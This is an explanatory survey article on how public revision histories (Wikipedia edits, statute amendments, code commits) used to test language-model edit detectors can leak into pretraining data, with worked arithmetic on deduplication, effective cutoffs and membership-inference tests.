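# Pretraining contamination of public revision histories used to test language-model detectors

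## Revision histories as test material, and what contamination means for them

A revision history is the stored sequence of a text's versions, usually with a date, an author and a short note for each change. Wikipedia keeps one for every article, several governments publish dated versions of their statutes, and programmers keep source code in repositories, where each saved change is called a commit. Researchers cut these histories into revision pairs (a passage before an edit and the same passage after it) and use them to test detectors, which are language models that judge whether an edit is material or cosmetic. A material edit changes what the text says, requires or does, while a cosmetic one changes wording, layout or naming without changing the meaning.

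Language models learn from large amounts of text, much of it from the public web. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers so that its predictions fit that text. Memorization occurs when the fit to a passage is so close that the model can later reproduce it. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) reports one definition, under which a string is memorized if a prompt shorter than the string can make the model produce it. The training cutoff is the date of the latest material in the training data, according to the developer. *LLM4SZZ* (2025), a paper on tracing bugs to the commits that introduced them, takes October 2023 as the cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and adds test commits from after that date. However, a stated cutoff can differ from the date that best matches a model's knowledge.

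Wikipedia, statute books and open-source code are all on the public web. A detector's pretraining data may therefore include both versions of a test passage, and perhaps an editor's note on the difference. If so, the detector's score partly reflects memorization.

### The detection task and its labels

Edits invented by researchers are a poor substitute for real revisions. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, trained a classifier on Wikipedia sentences that other researchers had altered by swapping words and by machine translation. Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 93 out of 100 on that dataset's own test but only 60 on real Wikipedia revisions, slightly below a crude rule that only measured how much text had changed.

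Real edits are also plentiful. Schuster and colleagues collected about 200 million Wikipedia revisions, used software to pick out the sentences most likely to contain a factual change, and gave 304,671 of them to human annotators, who marked 35% as factual. They counted an edit as factual if one version supports or refutes some claim and the other does not. Changing the sales figure for the Toyota Prius from 4.7 million to 5.264 million is therefore factual, but changing "stringent" to "drastic" in a sentence about quarantine is not. The best model they trained to identify factual edits scored 83.

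The item itself is simple. Take an invented statute on business registration:

> Version 1: "12. The registrar may refuse an application that carries no signature."
>
> Version 2: "12. The registrar shall refuse an application that carries no signature."
>
> Do the two versions differ in meaning, or only in wording? Answer MATERIAL or COSMETIC.

The correct answer is MATERIAL, because changing one word turned a power into a duty. A second item keeps "may" in both versions and changes only the section number, from 12 to 14, because the legislature inserted two new sections earlier in the act. The correct answer for that item is COSMETIC, provided that every cross-reference to the section was updated to match.

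*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), a test of legal question answering, shows why that proviso matters in practice. In the Thai Bankruptcy Act, a clause protecting third parties once referred to "the two preceding sections" and now names only section 115. The protection therefore no longer covers section 114, which changes the answer to a decided case, even though the edit looks like tidying. Of the test's 759 questions that rest on amended law, 428 involve a change to the rule and 331 a change only to the wording. Models that read today's text instead of the text in force at the time lost 0.45 points out of 10 on the first group and nothing on the second.

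Labels come from several sources, each with its own weakness. Paid annotators provide the cleanest labels. In *Re3*, Ruan, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2024) had three people label the intent of each of 11,648 sentence edits in 314 revised scientific papers. The intents fall into two groups, changes to surface language and changes to substance. Agreement was 0.78, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Some pairs remain debatable whoever labels them. For example, *WikiAtomicEdits* (2018) lists a sentence under "Minor Difference / Ambiguity" in which "in 1964" moves from a woman's arrival in Australia to her time at university.

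Commit messages take less effort to use but are less reliable, since developers often mention the main change and leave out the rest. In *SemaDiff*, Ayub, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) used messages and a refactoring detector only to filter candidates, then labelled 183 Java commits by hand, 88 as preserving the program's behaviour and 95 as changing it. The three labellers had to resolve 41 of them by discussion. One commit in the paper appears only to shorten a method, but the list that the method returns can no longer grow, so code that tries to add to it crashes.

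Reverts, where one Wikipedia user undoes another's edit, are plentiful, but they don't show whether an edit was material or cosmetic. *HelloFresh* (2024) counts an edit as accepted if its paragraph survives a number of later, unrelated edits (seven, for an article of 50 paragraphs). Survival is evidence that the community approved of the edit, but cosmetic and material edits can survive equally well.

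Language models increasingly do the labelling. In *AMEND++* (2026), a dataset of changes to the entry criteria of clinical trials, humans labelled only the test portion and models labelled the rest. For *DOCKET* (2026), Spangher, Peale and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini whether changes between proposed and final US federal rules were purely cosmetic or substantive. A second pass over the pairs first labelled cosmetic confirmed 3,485 and moved 1,972, or 36%, to substantive. Part of that shift may come from the second prompt, which included an instruction to prefer "substantive" when in doubt.

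Datasets also differ in which edits they count as changing meaning. *Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026) surveys the public collections of edits labelled by action or purpose. These come mostly from Wikipedia, academic papers and student essays, and range from a few dozen document pairs to 43 million sentence edits. In the scheme the survey describes as common, surface edits cover fluency and formatting, while meaning-changing edits cover elaboration, verification and simplification. That scheme counts removing redundancy as simplification, and so as a change of meaning, but Spangher and colleagues' prompt lists removing redundant clauses as cosmetic. The size of one edit is also a choice. *From Granular Revision Operations to Meaningful Revision Units* (Tian, Potter and colleagues, 2026) points out that software may record the change from "in a week" to "in a few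 weeks" as two operations, though the writer made one change.

Lan and colleagues also note that several collections keep the editors' comments, which make useful labels because they state the purpose of each edit. When those comments are public, they can enter the training data of the model under test.

### What the model may have seen

Exposure means that the training data contains one version, both versions, or the commentary on the edit. It can take five forms for the registrar's section.

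| State of exposure | What the training data held | What memory could add to the text on the page |
|---|---|---|
| Neither version | Nothing on section 12 | Nothing |
| Old only | The "may" text | The registrar has a choice |
| New only | The "shall" text | The registrar has a duty, with no sign that the duty is new |
| Both | Both texts, with no remark on the difference | Both rules, but no verdict on the edit |
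| Both with commentary | Both texts and an explanatory note that the amendment makes refusal mandatory | The answer |

Researchers disagree about which of these count as contamination. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, reserve the term for leaks that give a signal about the correct label. They class exposure to test inputs without labels as transductive learning, though they expect it to raise scores. Under their definition, only the bottom row clearly qualifies. A broader definition, which counts any exposure that can affect the score, suits revision pairs better, because a model trained on only one of two nearly identical texts could be biased toward a wrong verdict without having seen the label.

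Palavalli and colleagues also gave GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, further training on either test material or similar material from outside the test. The similar material often helped as much as the test material. A detector trained on a lot of legislation may therefore do well on section 12 without having memorized it.

### Why withholding the test set is not enough

The usual defence against contamination is to write new test items and keep them private. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) classify contamination by the defence it gets past and argue that keeping items private stops only one of the five kinds.

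| Type | What reaches the model | Example for statute amendments | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, in any form | Someone posts the test file online before training | Keep the items private |
| Derivative | The source from which the item's author worked | The statute's two versions and its explanatory notes are public | Control where sources come from |
| Temporal | The later event that settled the answer | A court has since ruled on what the amendment did | Use matters still unresolved at the cutoff |
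| Distributional | The general pattern of the items | Training data is full of "may" to "shall" exercises | Vary the items while preserving the skill they test |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test itself | The model looks up the bill on the web | Isolate the model and read its logs |

Angulo and colleagues call contamination direct if keeping the test private would have prevented the exposure, and derivative if it would not. Suppose a team writes 500 revision-pair items tomorrow and stores them on a disconnected computer. No model can have trained on the test file, but every pair consists of sentences that a legislature published years ago, so any model trained on the statute book was exposed to them. Keeping the file private could not have prevented that exposure, so the contamination is derivative and the test is "contaminated upon creation".

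Their own example is a set of private questions built from published medical case reports. The question writer at least rephrases the source, whereas a revision pair usually copies it word for word. The team adds only the label, and even the label is not new if a public note already states the amendment's effect.

Temporal contamination is a model's exposure during training to what happened after an edit. In *HelloFresh*, an edit's label depends on whether later editors left it alone, so training on a later copy of the article exposes the model to that outcome.

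Whether public sources harm a particular test has to be checked empirically. Akarajaradwong and colleagues withhold 500 questions completely, so models cannot train on the questions themselves, but all 500 are drawn from decisions of Thai courts applying published law. Even so, only five of the open-weight models they tested (models anyone can download) could recall any Thai law without a search tool. Angulo and colleagues count earlier access as contamination only when it lets a model reach its score by some means other than the ability the score is supposed to show. Remembered statutes are therefore a greater problem for a test of whether a model can compare two texts than for a test of whether it knows the law.

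Evaluators seldom address derivative contamination. Independent coders working for Angulo and colleagues checked model documentation, benchmark papers and outside evaluations for it. Of the 38 documents included, 11% mentioned it and none gave a full account.

### Inflation and its arithmetic

Inflation is a difference between something observed and something that did not happen:

inflation = measured score − the score the same detector would have had without exposure

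When the score is plain accuracy, the share of items answered correctly, the inflation equals the share of items exposed multiplied by the average effect of exposure on those items. Suppose a detector would get 70% right without exposure, 40% of the items were in its training data, and exposure adds 15 points on those items. It then scores 85% on the exposed items and 70% on the others, for an overall accuracy of 0.40 × 85% + 0.60 × 70% = 76%. The inflation is 6 points, which is 0.40 × 15. This calculation doesn't work for scores such as F1, which are not simple averages over items, though the definition of inflation still holds.

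When Ayub and colleagues asked three language models to classify their commits directly, the models scored 78%, 83% and 86%. With scores this close, a difference of six percentage points can decide the ranking.

Exposure can also lower a score, so a small net change can hide large effects that offset each other. Suppose 10% of the items appeared in pretraining with commentary and scored 30 points higher as a result, while another 20% appeared only in their old version and scored 10 points lower. The overall score would rise by just 1 point (3 minus 2), even though exposure affected 30% of the items.

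The unexposed score is hard to get because the unexposed detector does not normally exist. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment that created one by training the small model GPT-2 from scratch three times, once on an ordinary corpus, once on the same corpus plus the test texts, and once on the corpus plus the test texts, the prompt and the correct answers. Subtracting the first model's score from either of the others gives the inflation directly. Nobody outside the developer can do this with a large commercial model, and it would be very expensive even for the developer.

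### Measurements on edit detection itself

No published study appears to have measured contamination on the task of telling material edits from cosmetic ones. Ayub and colleagues studied the closest task but did not measure whether the models had seen the test commits in training. They picked recent commits to lower that risk and pointed out that the models still made mistakes. The mistakes rule out perfect recall, but exposure could still have raised the scores. A detector that scores 86% might have scored 80% without it. Ayub and colleagues also gave each model the commit's web address along with the changed code, which could have helped the model recall the commit.

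Related work on code is often no more careful. *Software Refactoring Research with Large Language Models* (2026), a review of studies on restructuring code, tabulates the studies' precautions against leakage, and many entries are "not mentioned". One of the precautions listed is a train/test split, which keeps test items out of the researchers' own training step but does not address whether those items were in the model's pretraining data.

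The closest measurement comes from work on untangling, which means separating unrelated changes that a programmer bundled into one commit. *LLM-Driven Collaborative Model for Untangling Commits via Explicit and Implicit Dependency Reasoning* (2025) compares results on older public datasets with results on 300 commits made after the release of the underlying model, DeepSeek-V3. The paper's system scored 72% on the old C# commits and 70% on the new ones, and 69% and 66% on Java. A plain prompted model fell from 60% to 57% on C# and from 59% to 55% on Java. The paper concludes that performance comes from reasoning and not from memorization. But all four scores were lower on the new commits, as they would be if contamination had inflated the old scores. If each new score were a simple share of 300 commits, its standard error would be nearly 3 points, so the comparison can't confirm or rule out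 inflation of 2 to 4 points.

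## How old versions, new versions and commentary reach training data

Developers build pretraining corpora from a few large downloads, mainly crawls of the public web, plus Wikipedia, code repositories and scientific papers. Few deliberately collect revision histories. Most of the web text comes from Common Crawl, an organisation that saves public web pages and publishes each round of crawling as a separate collection. Its crawlers revisit the same addresses many times, so if a page changes between visits, both versions can enter a corpus. Commentary on the change is usually on other pages, so it enters the corpus separately.

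### Wikipedia dumps, web crawls and copies

Wikipedia publishes exports of its text, called dumps, and corpora normally take the articles as they stood on one date. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the research institute Ai2, lists a dump from March 2023, although the web pages in the model's training data run to the end of 2024. Such a dump holds each article once, so it supplies only one side of a revision pair. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* that only 0.39% of the pages in a dataset of English Wikipedia were near-duplicates of another page, and most of those were automatically generated pages such as sports results. The figure was 13.63% in a collection of news pages from Common Crawl.

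Web crawls can capture both old and new versions of an article. Ai2 drew on 104 Common Crawl collections, from mid-2013 to December 2024. A Wikipedia article edited throughout that period could appear in dozens of versions, some from Wikipedia itself and others from outdated copies on other sites.

Crawlers have more trouble reaching the revision history itself. Wikipedia's software, MediaWiki, serves current articles at one set of addresses and old versions and side-by-side comparisons ("diffs") at another. A site owner can ask crawlers to avoid some addresses by listing them in a file named robots.txt. Semantic MediaWiki's *Reduce server load with a robots.txt file* suggests rules that allow crawling of articles but disallow the directory that serves histories and diffs. Heusel's commit *Merge branch 'archwiki-robots.txt' into 'master'* sets similar rules for ArchWiki, the manual of the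 Arch Linux operating system, and explicitly names the diff and old-version addresses. Rules like these on Wikipedia would keep its histories out of any crawl that obeys them. Compliance is voluntary, but histories do seem to be scarce in crawled text. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2022), in *PEER*, gave that scarcity as their reason for training an editing model on Wikipedia's downloadable edit history instead.

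A crawl tends to collect versions of an article as separate pages, with nothing to indicate that one is a revision of another. The training data then includes both texts but no commentary on how they differ.

### *Dated Data* and effective cutoffs

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, devised a way to find out which versions of Wikipedia a model had mostly learned from, without access to its training data. They took 5,000 of the most edited articles and downloaded each one as it stood every month from April 2016 to April 2023, which makes 85 versions per article. They then measured each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of every version. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text:

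perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it))

Here N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20. Text that appeared often in a model's training data tends to have a lower perplexity.

For each month, Cheng and colleagues discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of the perplexity measurements and averaged the rest. They then rescaled each model's curve to run from 0 to 1, because raw perplexities from unrelated models are not comparable. The month with the lowest value is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia, the date of the version its predictions fit best. The same model can have a different effective cutoff for news or law. The low point is often shallow, so they advise treating the cutoff as a range of dates.

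They also checked the curves against the training data of models whose corpora are public, indexing nearly 4 trillion tokens. For each of the 5,000 articles, they used a keyword search to find the ten most similar documents. They then computed the edit distance (the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another) from each document to all 85 versions of the article, and divided it by the document's length. If the result for the closest version was below 0.2, they counted the document as a copy from that version's month. When versions tied, they split the count evenly between the months.

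The two methods largely agreed. The curves for three model families trained on the Pile, an open corpus from 2020, had a sharp low point at March 2020, the date of the Pile's Wikipedia dump, which its makers had deliberately included three times. RedPajama, a later model, was trained on data that included a March 2023 dump, but its curve was lowest in mid-2019 because more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in that data matched versions from before 2023. Most of these old copies came from Common Crawl, where even a 2023 crawl contains versions of articles dating back to 2016.

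Excluding wikipedia.org does not prevent exposure either. FalconRW was trained only on web pages, with everything from wikipedia.org removed. Its curve was still lowest around January 2020, and the search found Wikipedia text in its data under other domain names.

News articles provided a check because most of them do not change after publication. On *New York Times* articles, the perplexity of the Pile-trained models began to rise in early 2020, when their web data ended, so the method recovered the stated cutoff where each text had only one version. The Wikipedia results held across model sizes, and samples of 100 articles gave the same dates as the full 5,000.

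These results apply only partly to individual revision pairs. Heavily edited articles are probably also heavily copied, so obscure pages may have fewer old versions in circulation. More importantly, an effective cutoff describes a whole resource, not a single page. Suppose exposure to the amended registrar's section raises the probability that a model gives to "shall" from 0.2 to 0.8. Over a passage of 512 tokens, that one word lowers perplexity by about 0.3%, which is usually too small to detect on a single page but can show up in an average over many. A best fit to 2019 also doesn't mean that the 2022 text was missing, since RedPajama's data contained both.

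Cheng and colleagues have released their list of pages and their perplexity measurements. They also tested models whose training data is not public, and found early effective cutoffs for Mistral and Llama 2 and one around 2021 for Gemma. Marone points out in Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) that, without the data, nobody can verify those results as the team did for open models.

### Why deduplication misses versions

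Developers do try to remove repeated text, a step called deduplication. They have three main tools, and each treats a revision pair differently.

The simplest deduplication method removes exact copies by computing a short code, or hash, from each document's full text and keeping one document per hash. For Olmo 3, this removed 67% of the web documents that had passed earlier filters. But changing a single character changes the hash, so this step leaves roughly one copy of each distinct version of a frequently crawled page.

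The second tool looks for near-duplicates. It breaks each document into short overlapping sequences of tokens and computes the Jaccard similarity of two documents:

J = sequences found in both documents ÷ sequences found in either

Ai2's developers used sequences of five tokens and aimed to catch pairs with a similarity of at least 0.80. Whether a revision pair reaches that level depends on the length of the page. The registrar's sentence ("The registrar may refuse an application that carries no signature") contains six five-word sequences. Changing "may" to "shall" alters three of them, so the two versions share 3 sequences out of 9, and J is 0.33. If a website put that section on its own page, the program would keep both versions. In the middle of a 1,000-word page, the same change would alter only 5 of 996 sequences, so J would be 0.99 and the program would treat the two pages as duplicates.

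Long pages escape deduplication once they have enough small changes. About 23 scattered one-word changes, even trivial ones, bring a 1,000-word page's similarity below 0.80. Cheng and colleagues found two versions of the article on the Qing dynasty in FalconRW's data that differ only in their reference numbers, which are each one higher in the second version. The passage they reproduce has a renumbered reference about every 28 words, and a page with changes at that density would have a similarity of about 0.70.

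The comparison is also approximate, because computing J for every pair in a corpus of billions would take too long. A method called MinHash condenses each document into a set of hash values, sorts them into groups, and flags two documents if at least one group matches exactly. With 26 groups of 11 values, as in Olmo 3, the probability of flagging a pair with similarity s is:

P = 1 − (1 − s¹¹)²⁶

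This gives 90% for a similarity of 0.80 and about 40% for 0.70. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), which documents the corpus used to train the Falcon models, also lists approximation as one reason duplicates get through. Another is that the shared text may make up too little of the document.

Deduplication misses more page versions when a corpus is so large that developers process it in batches. Ai2's developers split 12.7 billion documents into 32 batches and looked for near-duplicates only within each batch. If documents fall into batches at random, any two versions of a page have a 1 in 32 chance of being compared. Even if the program caught every near-duplicate within a batch, between eight and nine of every ten versions of a page would survive on average. Grouping documents by web address would catch more of these versions, but not copies on other sites.

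When the program finds a group of near-duplicates, it keeps the one with the latest crawl date, which does not always have the latest text. For example, a copy site crawled in December 2024 may still carry the 2018 version of an article, and the program would keep that copy over Wikipedia's own page crawled a month earlier.

The third tool removes long passages that appear in more than one document. Lee and colleagues remove any run of at least 50 tokens from one of the two documents that share it. In a revision pair, this can delete nearly everything except the edit from one version, leaving a word such as "may" without its sentence. Ai2's developers removed runs of at least 500 bytes, as well as short fragments between two such runs. In a page with one small edit, that fragment is the edit. They ran this step on separate batches too, so it also misses most pairs.

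Deduplication can also miss duplicates. The rules for C4, a corpus from 2019, keep only one copy of any repeated run of three sentences. Cheng and colleagues still found that it contained two copies of the article on Natalie Portman, differing only in spacing. RedPajama's web data contained ten identical copies of the article on Adam Sandler.

### What corpora from 2025 and 2026 document

The corpora in *Dated Data* are from 2023 or earlier, and newer documentation describes two different deduplication policies. Olmo 3's developers searched for exact copies across all their crawls and for near-duplicates across crawls within each batch. FineWeb, an open corpus of web pages from mid-2013 to mid-2025, is deduplicated within each crawl but not between crawls.

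For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million articles by state media outlets from FineWeb and its multilingual companion. Deduplicating across the whole collection would have left 58 million. Since most news articles don't change after publication, many of the repeats are probably the same text. A Wikipedia article or a statute crawled equally often would add a new version after each edit, and a policy like FineWeb's would keep every version.

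Li and colleagues found that, starting in late 2024, the number of pages from editorially independent outlets fell several-fold, which they attribute to publishers opting out of crawling. A site that opts out stops supplying new versions of its pages, but copies of older versions may remain available elsewhere.

Newer models still fit old versions of Wikipedia best. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) applied the *Dated Data* method to five more models and combined the results with those for eight of the original models.

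| Model | End of training data | Best-fitting version of Wikipedia | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | September 2020 | March 2020 | 6 |
| FalconRW 7B | January or February 2023 | January 2020 | 36–37 |
| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | June 2019 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 55 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | 63 |

The average gap across all 13 models was 2.71 years. If the five new measurements used the original page versions, which end in April 2023, a model trained on data up to December 2023 would have a gap of at least eight months. Those eight months would account for only a small part of a gap of four or five years.

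van Adrichem and colleagues treat the gap as an error, since their aim was to estimate when a model's training data ends. They propose a different test, which prompts the model with the words "In 2022 there" and checks whether it continues with "was" or "is". The first year for which the past tense becomes less likely than the present or future was off by only 0.85 years on average. For OLMo 2 7B, it was 2024. The same model can therefore have up-to-date habits of grammar and still predict the 2018 text of Wikipedia best.

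An edit from 2021 is well before this model's training cutoff, but the training data may still contain the old half of the revision pair more often than the new. Answers to factual questions show a similar pattern. *TiC-LM* (2025), a benchmark for updating models over time, cites Zhao and colleagues (2024), who found that models mostly answer from knowledge years older than their cutoff.

Wikipedia content can also reach a model in later stages of training. After the main pretraining stage, Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on a smaller mix that included 3 billion tokens of synthetic question-and-answer text made from Wikipedia. The main stage contained only 2.5 billion tokens from the Wikipedia and Wikibooks dumps. A question based on an article can include a fact that an edit changed without repeating the edited sentence, so deduplication would not match the question to the sentence.

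Ai2 also filtered this later mix for overlap with test data. Such a filter covers only tests that the developers know about, so it does not protect a revision-pair test that someone later builds from the same public pages.

### Code repositories and statutes

Code corpora usually start from snapshots, which hold one version of each file in a repository as it stood on a given date, just as a Wikipedia dump holds one version of each article. Olmo 3's code came from Stack-Edu, a selection of educational files from the code-hosting site GitHub, and made up 409 billion tokens, about 7% of the main training mix. Older versions enter snapshots through copies, because programmers fork repositories (copy a whole project) and paste libraries into their own projects, where the code may stay unchanged for years.

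Commits, issues and pull requests include commentary as well as versions. An issue is a public report of a problem, and a pull request is a proposed change with discussion. Hosting sites show them as ordinary web pages. The page for Heusel's change to the ArchWiki rules, for instance, has the message, the author and the affected file together, so any crawler that saves it stores the edit with its explanation. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test built from this material. Each problem pairs an issue from an open-source Python project with the pull request that fixed it, and many model developers train on those projects. In OpenAI's audit of what models could reproduce, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment that one of the fixes had deleted, so text from before an edit does reach training data.

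There is much less evidence on statutes. Cheng and colleagues group legal texts with Wikipedia as resources that change often. Their hypothetical example is a person who asks for tax advice from a model that is advertised as current to 2023 but best fits the 2022 tax code. They did not test any legal texts, so what follows is an inference from how governments publish laws.

Most readers use a consolidated text, which is a statute with every amendment so far written into it. Some publishers replace the old text at the same address after each amendment, so repeated crawls can collect successive versions. Others keep each dated version at its own address, so a single crawl may collect several. Old wording also persists in court judgments, which quote a provision as it stood when the dispute arose and stay online after the law changes. Textbooks and law firms' web pages also preserve old wording.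 As a result, "may" could outnumber "shall" in a corpus's copies of the registrar's section for years after the amendment.

Amending acts are another source of edits, one that Wikipedia lacks. Many are lists of instructions, such as "in section 12, for 'may' substitute 'shall'". Each instruction states a whole edit but doesn't resemble the consolidated text from before or after it, so deduplication tools would not remove it.

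### How commentary travels

Each kind of commentary has its own way into a corpus.

| Commentary | Where it usually appears | What it might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia edit summary | History pages and edit-history downloads | "Fixed typo" or "updated sales figure" |
| Wikipedia talk page | A wiki page beside the article | Editors' reasons for changing a claim |
| Commit message | The repository's log and the commit's web page | "Rename variable, no change in behaviour" |
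| Release notes | Documentation sites, and often a file in the repository | Which release added or removed a feature |
| Security advisory | Public databases of software flaws | What an attacker could do before the fix |
| Explanatory note | The government's page for a bill or act | The intended legal effect of an amendment |

Edit summaries are the hardest for an ordinary crawl to collect, because they appear on history pages, which crawling rules often block. Talk pages are easier to collect. Semantic MediaWiki's suggested rules leave them open, and *Search engine indexing (proposal)*, a page by Wikipedia editors, proposes closing all talk pages to crawlers by default, which suggests that they were open at the time. Release notes, advisories and explanatory notes are meant for a wide readership, so their publishers have good reason to allow crawling.

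A developer can also train on edit summaries deliberately, and *PEER* is the clearest case. Schick and colleagues downloaded Wikipedia's edit history as of February 2022. They discarded edits that other users later reverted, that came from automated accounts or that touched more than two paragraphs. They also removed every page that appeared in their test sets. That left almost 7 million edits for training, each with the old text, the new text and the edit summary if there was one.

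They used these to train several versions of a model with 3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The main version learned to produce the comment and then the new text from the old text and some reference documents. Another learned to produce the old text from the new. A third, PEER-Explain, learned to write the comment from the old and new texts. Its task is very close to a detector's, since a comment such as "fix grammar errors" amounts to a verdict of COSMETIC.

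The results from Schick and colleagues also show that even brief comments, which they call noisy, narrow down what an edit did. When the main model received the editor's comment along with the old text, it reproduced the new text exactly in 23.1% of test cases, compared with 18.0% for a version trained and tested without comments. Without reference documents, the figures were 19.8% with comments and 13.5% without. Because the comments were in the prompt, the experiment doesn't measure what the model remembered from training.

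General-purpose models may have had less of this kind of training. The Wikipedia source that Ai2 lists for Olmo 3 contains article text with the markup removed, not edits with comments. But Schick and colleagues announced that they would release their training data, and any such release gives later developers revision pairs with comments already attached. A team that tests a detector on Wikipedia edits from before 2022 would need to know whether the developer used such a release.

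OpenAI's account of SWE-bench Verified includes a case in which a model showed knowledge of an edit during a test. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, including one from Django, a widely used web framework. The hidden tests required a new parameter named edit_only, which the problem description did not mention. The model's written reasoning mentioned that such a parameter existed and was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django did add it in version 4.1.

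OpenAI takes this as a sign that the model had information from Django's release notes. The quoted reasoning does not name a source, and the model could have learned the same thing from the manual, later code or programmers' discussions. In any case, the fact was not in the prompt. The task was to repair code, but the same fact would help a detector judge edits. If a test item showed the Django code before and after that change, a model that had learned that the parameter was new in 4.1 would already have grounds to answer MATERIAL.

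Commentary can therefore reveal a label even to a model that memorized neither version. The prompt supplies both texts, so the model only has to connect a detail in the prompt, such as a section number or a function name, with a remark from its training data. For the registrar's section, that remark might be "since the amendment, the registrar must refuse unsigned applications". One remark can also reveal the labels of many items. For example, a release note describing a version as containing only formatting changes reveals that every revision pair from that version is cosmetic.

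These remarks are also harder to filter out than the texts they describe. A popular change produces release notes, news items, forum answers and tutorials that state the same fact in different words. Near-duplicate removal compares wording, so it leaves them in place. If a developer removed every copy of the old "may" text, the corpus would still contain the explanatory note, the law firms' summaries and the amending act.

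A remark about an edit may be wrong or incomplete, as commit messages often are, and it may predate the edit. Governments often publish explanatory notes with a bill, months before the statute changes, and programmers discuss a pull request before they merge it. A model can therefore be trained on a description of an edit before the new version exists.

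## Testing whether a model has seen a revision pair

An evaluator who suspects exposure can search the training data, measure the probability the model gives to each version, or prompt the model. The choice depends on access. Few developers publish their training data, anyone can compute probabilities with an open-weight model, and commercial models often return only text. The table lists the main tests in order of the access they need, from most to least.

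| Test | Access needed | Input | Output | Main ways it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus lookup | Training data | A passage from either version, or a remark on the edit | Matching documents | Misses reworded text; a match does not prove memory |
| Activation probe | Model weights | Suspect pairs and comparable unseen pairs | Whether the model's internal numbers separate the two groups | Can pick up topic or date instead; misses weak traces |
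| Likelihood test | Token probabilities | Both versions | Which version the model favours, and by how much | Natural wording looks familiar; exposure to both versions can look like exposure to neither |
| Recall test | Text output | One version, or the name of the edit | The missing version or the change | The model can guess right; failure proves little |
| Version attribution | Text output | One version and two possible sources | A choice of source | The content can give the answer away |

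### Corpus lookup

Only a search of the training data shows directly what it contained. In *VulKey*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used such a search to check their system for repairing security flaws in code. The system builds on StarCoder, an open model whose developers provide a search tool for its training data. They searched for 435 test samples from PrimeVul, a collection of real vulnerabilities with their fixes, and found that 13 overlapped with the training data. The system repaired only 2 of the 13, so Li and colleagues judged the effect of memorization negligible.

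At the system's overall success rate of 31.5%, about 4 of the 13 would have been repairs. Chance alone would produce 2 or fewer about one time in six. There is therefore no sign that the overlap helped, but 13 cases are too few to rule out a modest effect. The search also covered only the input code, the version before the fix. A model that had seen only that version would not have memorized the repair.

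*Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (Ramos, Canelas et al., 2024) searched for whole repositories in The Stack, a large public code corpus. The latest version contained 80% of the projects behind Defects4J, a widely used set of Java bugs, and 39% of those behind the newer GitBug-Java. Finding a project in the corpus doesn't establish that a particular fix is there too, because the project's programmers may have made the fix after the corpus's end date.

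Searching for short phrases gives false matches too. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, took texts that were not in the Pile's training portion and measured what share of their seven-word sequences appeared there. The average was 32.5% for Wikipedia, 62.3% for court opinions and 76.9% for GitHub code.

The search string for a revision pair therefore has to include the changed words and enough context to be distinctive. In the registrar's section, "an application that carries no signature" would match both versions, while "the registrar shall refuse an application" would match only the new one. A search for either string would miss a law firm's remark that refusal is now mandatory, so the evaluator has to search for commentary separately, using several wordings.

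### Likelihood tests on the changed words

If the training data is closed but the model's token probabilities are available, evaluators can try membership inference, which means judging from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. The simplest method computes the model's loss on the text (the logarithm of perplexity) and treats a low loss as a sign of exposure. Some texts are easy to predict without exposure, so other methods correct for this by subtracting a second model's loss, dividing by the text's compressed size, comparing the text with slightly altered copies, or counting only the least probable tokens.

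These methods barely work on pretraining data. Duan and colleagues tried five of them on models trained on the Pile, using texts from its training and test portions. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen seen text scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen unseen one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a model with 12 billion parameters, the best method reached 0.58 for Wikipedia and 0.69 for GitHub code. Duan and colleagues attribute the weak results to the size of the corpus, which the models trained on only about once, and to the many phrases that seen and unseen texts share.

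Earlier studies reported much better results, but many used test sets in which the seen and unseen texts also differ in date. WikiMIA, for example, uses Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 as seen texts and pages from 2023 onwards as unseen texts. A classifier can separate these by vocabulary without using the model. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) describes simple classifiers of this kind that beat the best membership methods on eight datasets. In *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), membership methods also separated older Wikipedia text from post-2023 text when the model had seen neither.

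The same mistake is easy to make with revision histories, because the new version is always later than the old one. An evaluator who treats versions from 2019 as seen and versions from after the training cutoff as unseen may be measuring when the texts were written instead of whether the model has seen them. Comparing texts from just before and just after the cutoff reduces the difference in date. But as *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) points out, it is then hard to be sure that the later texts are unseen, and much older texts still lack a fair comparison.

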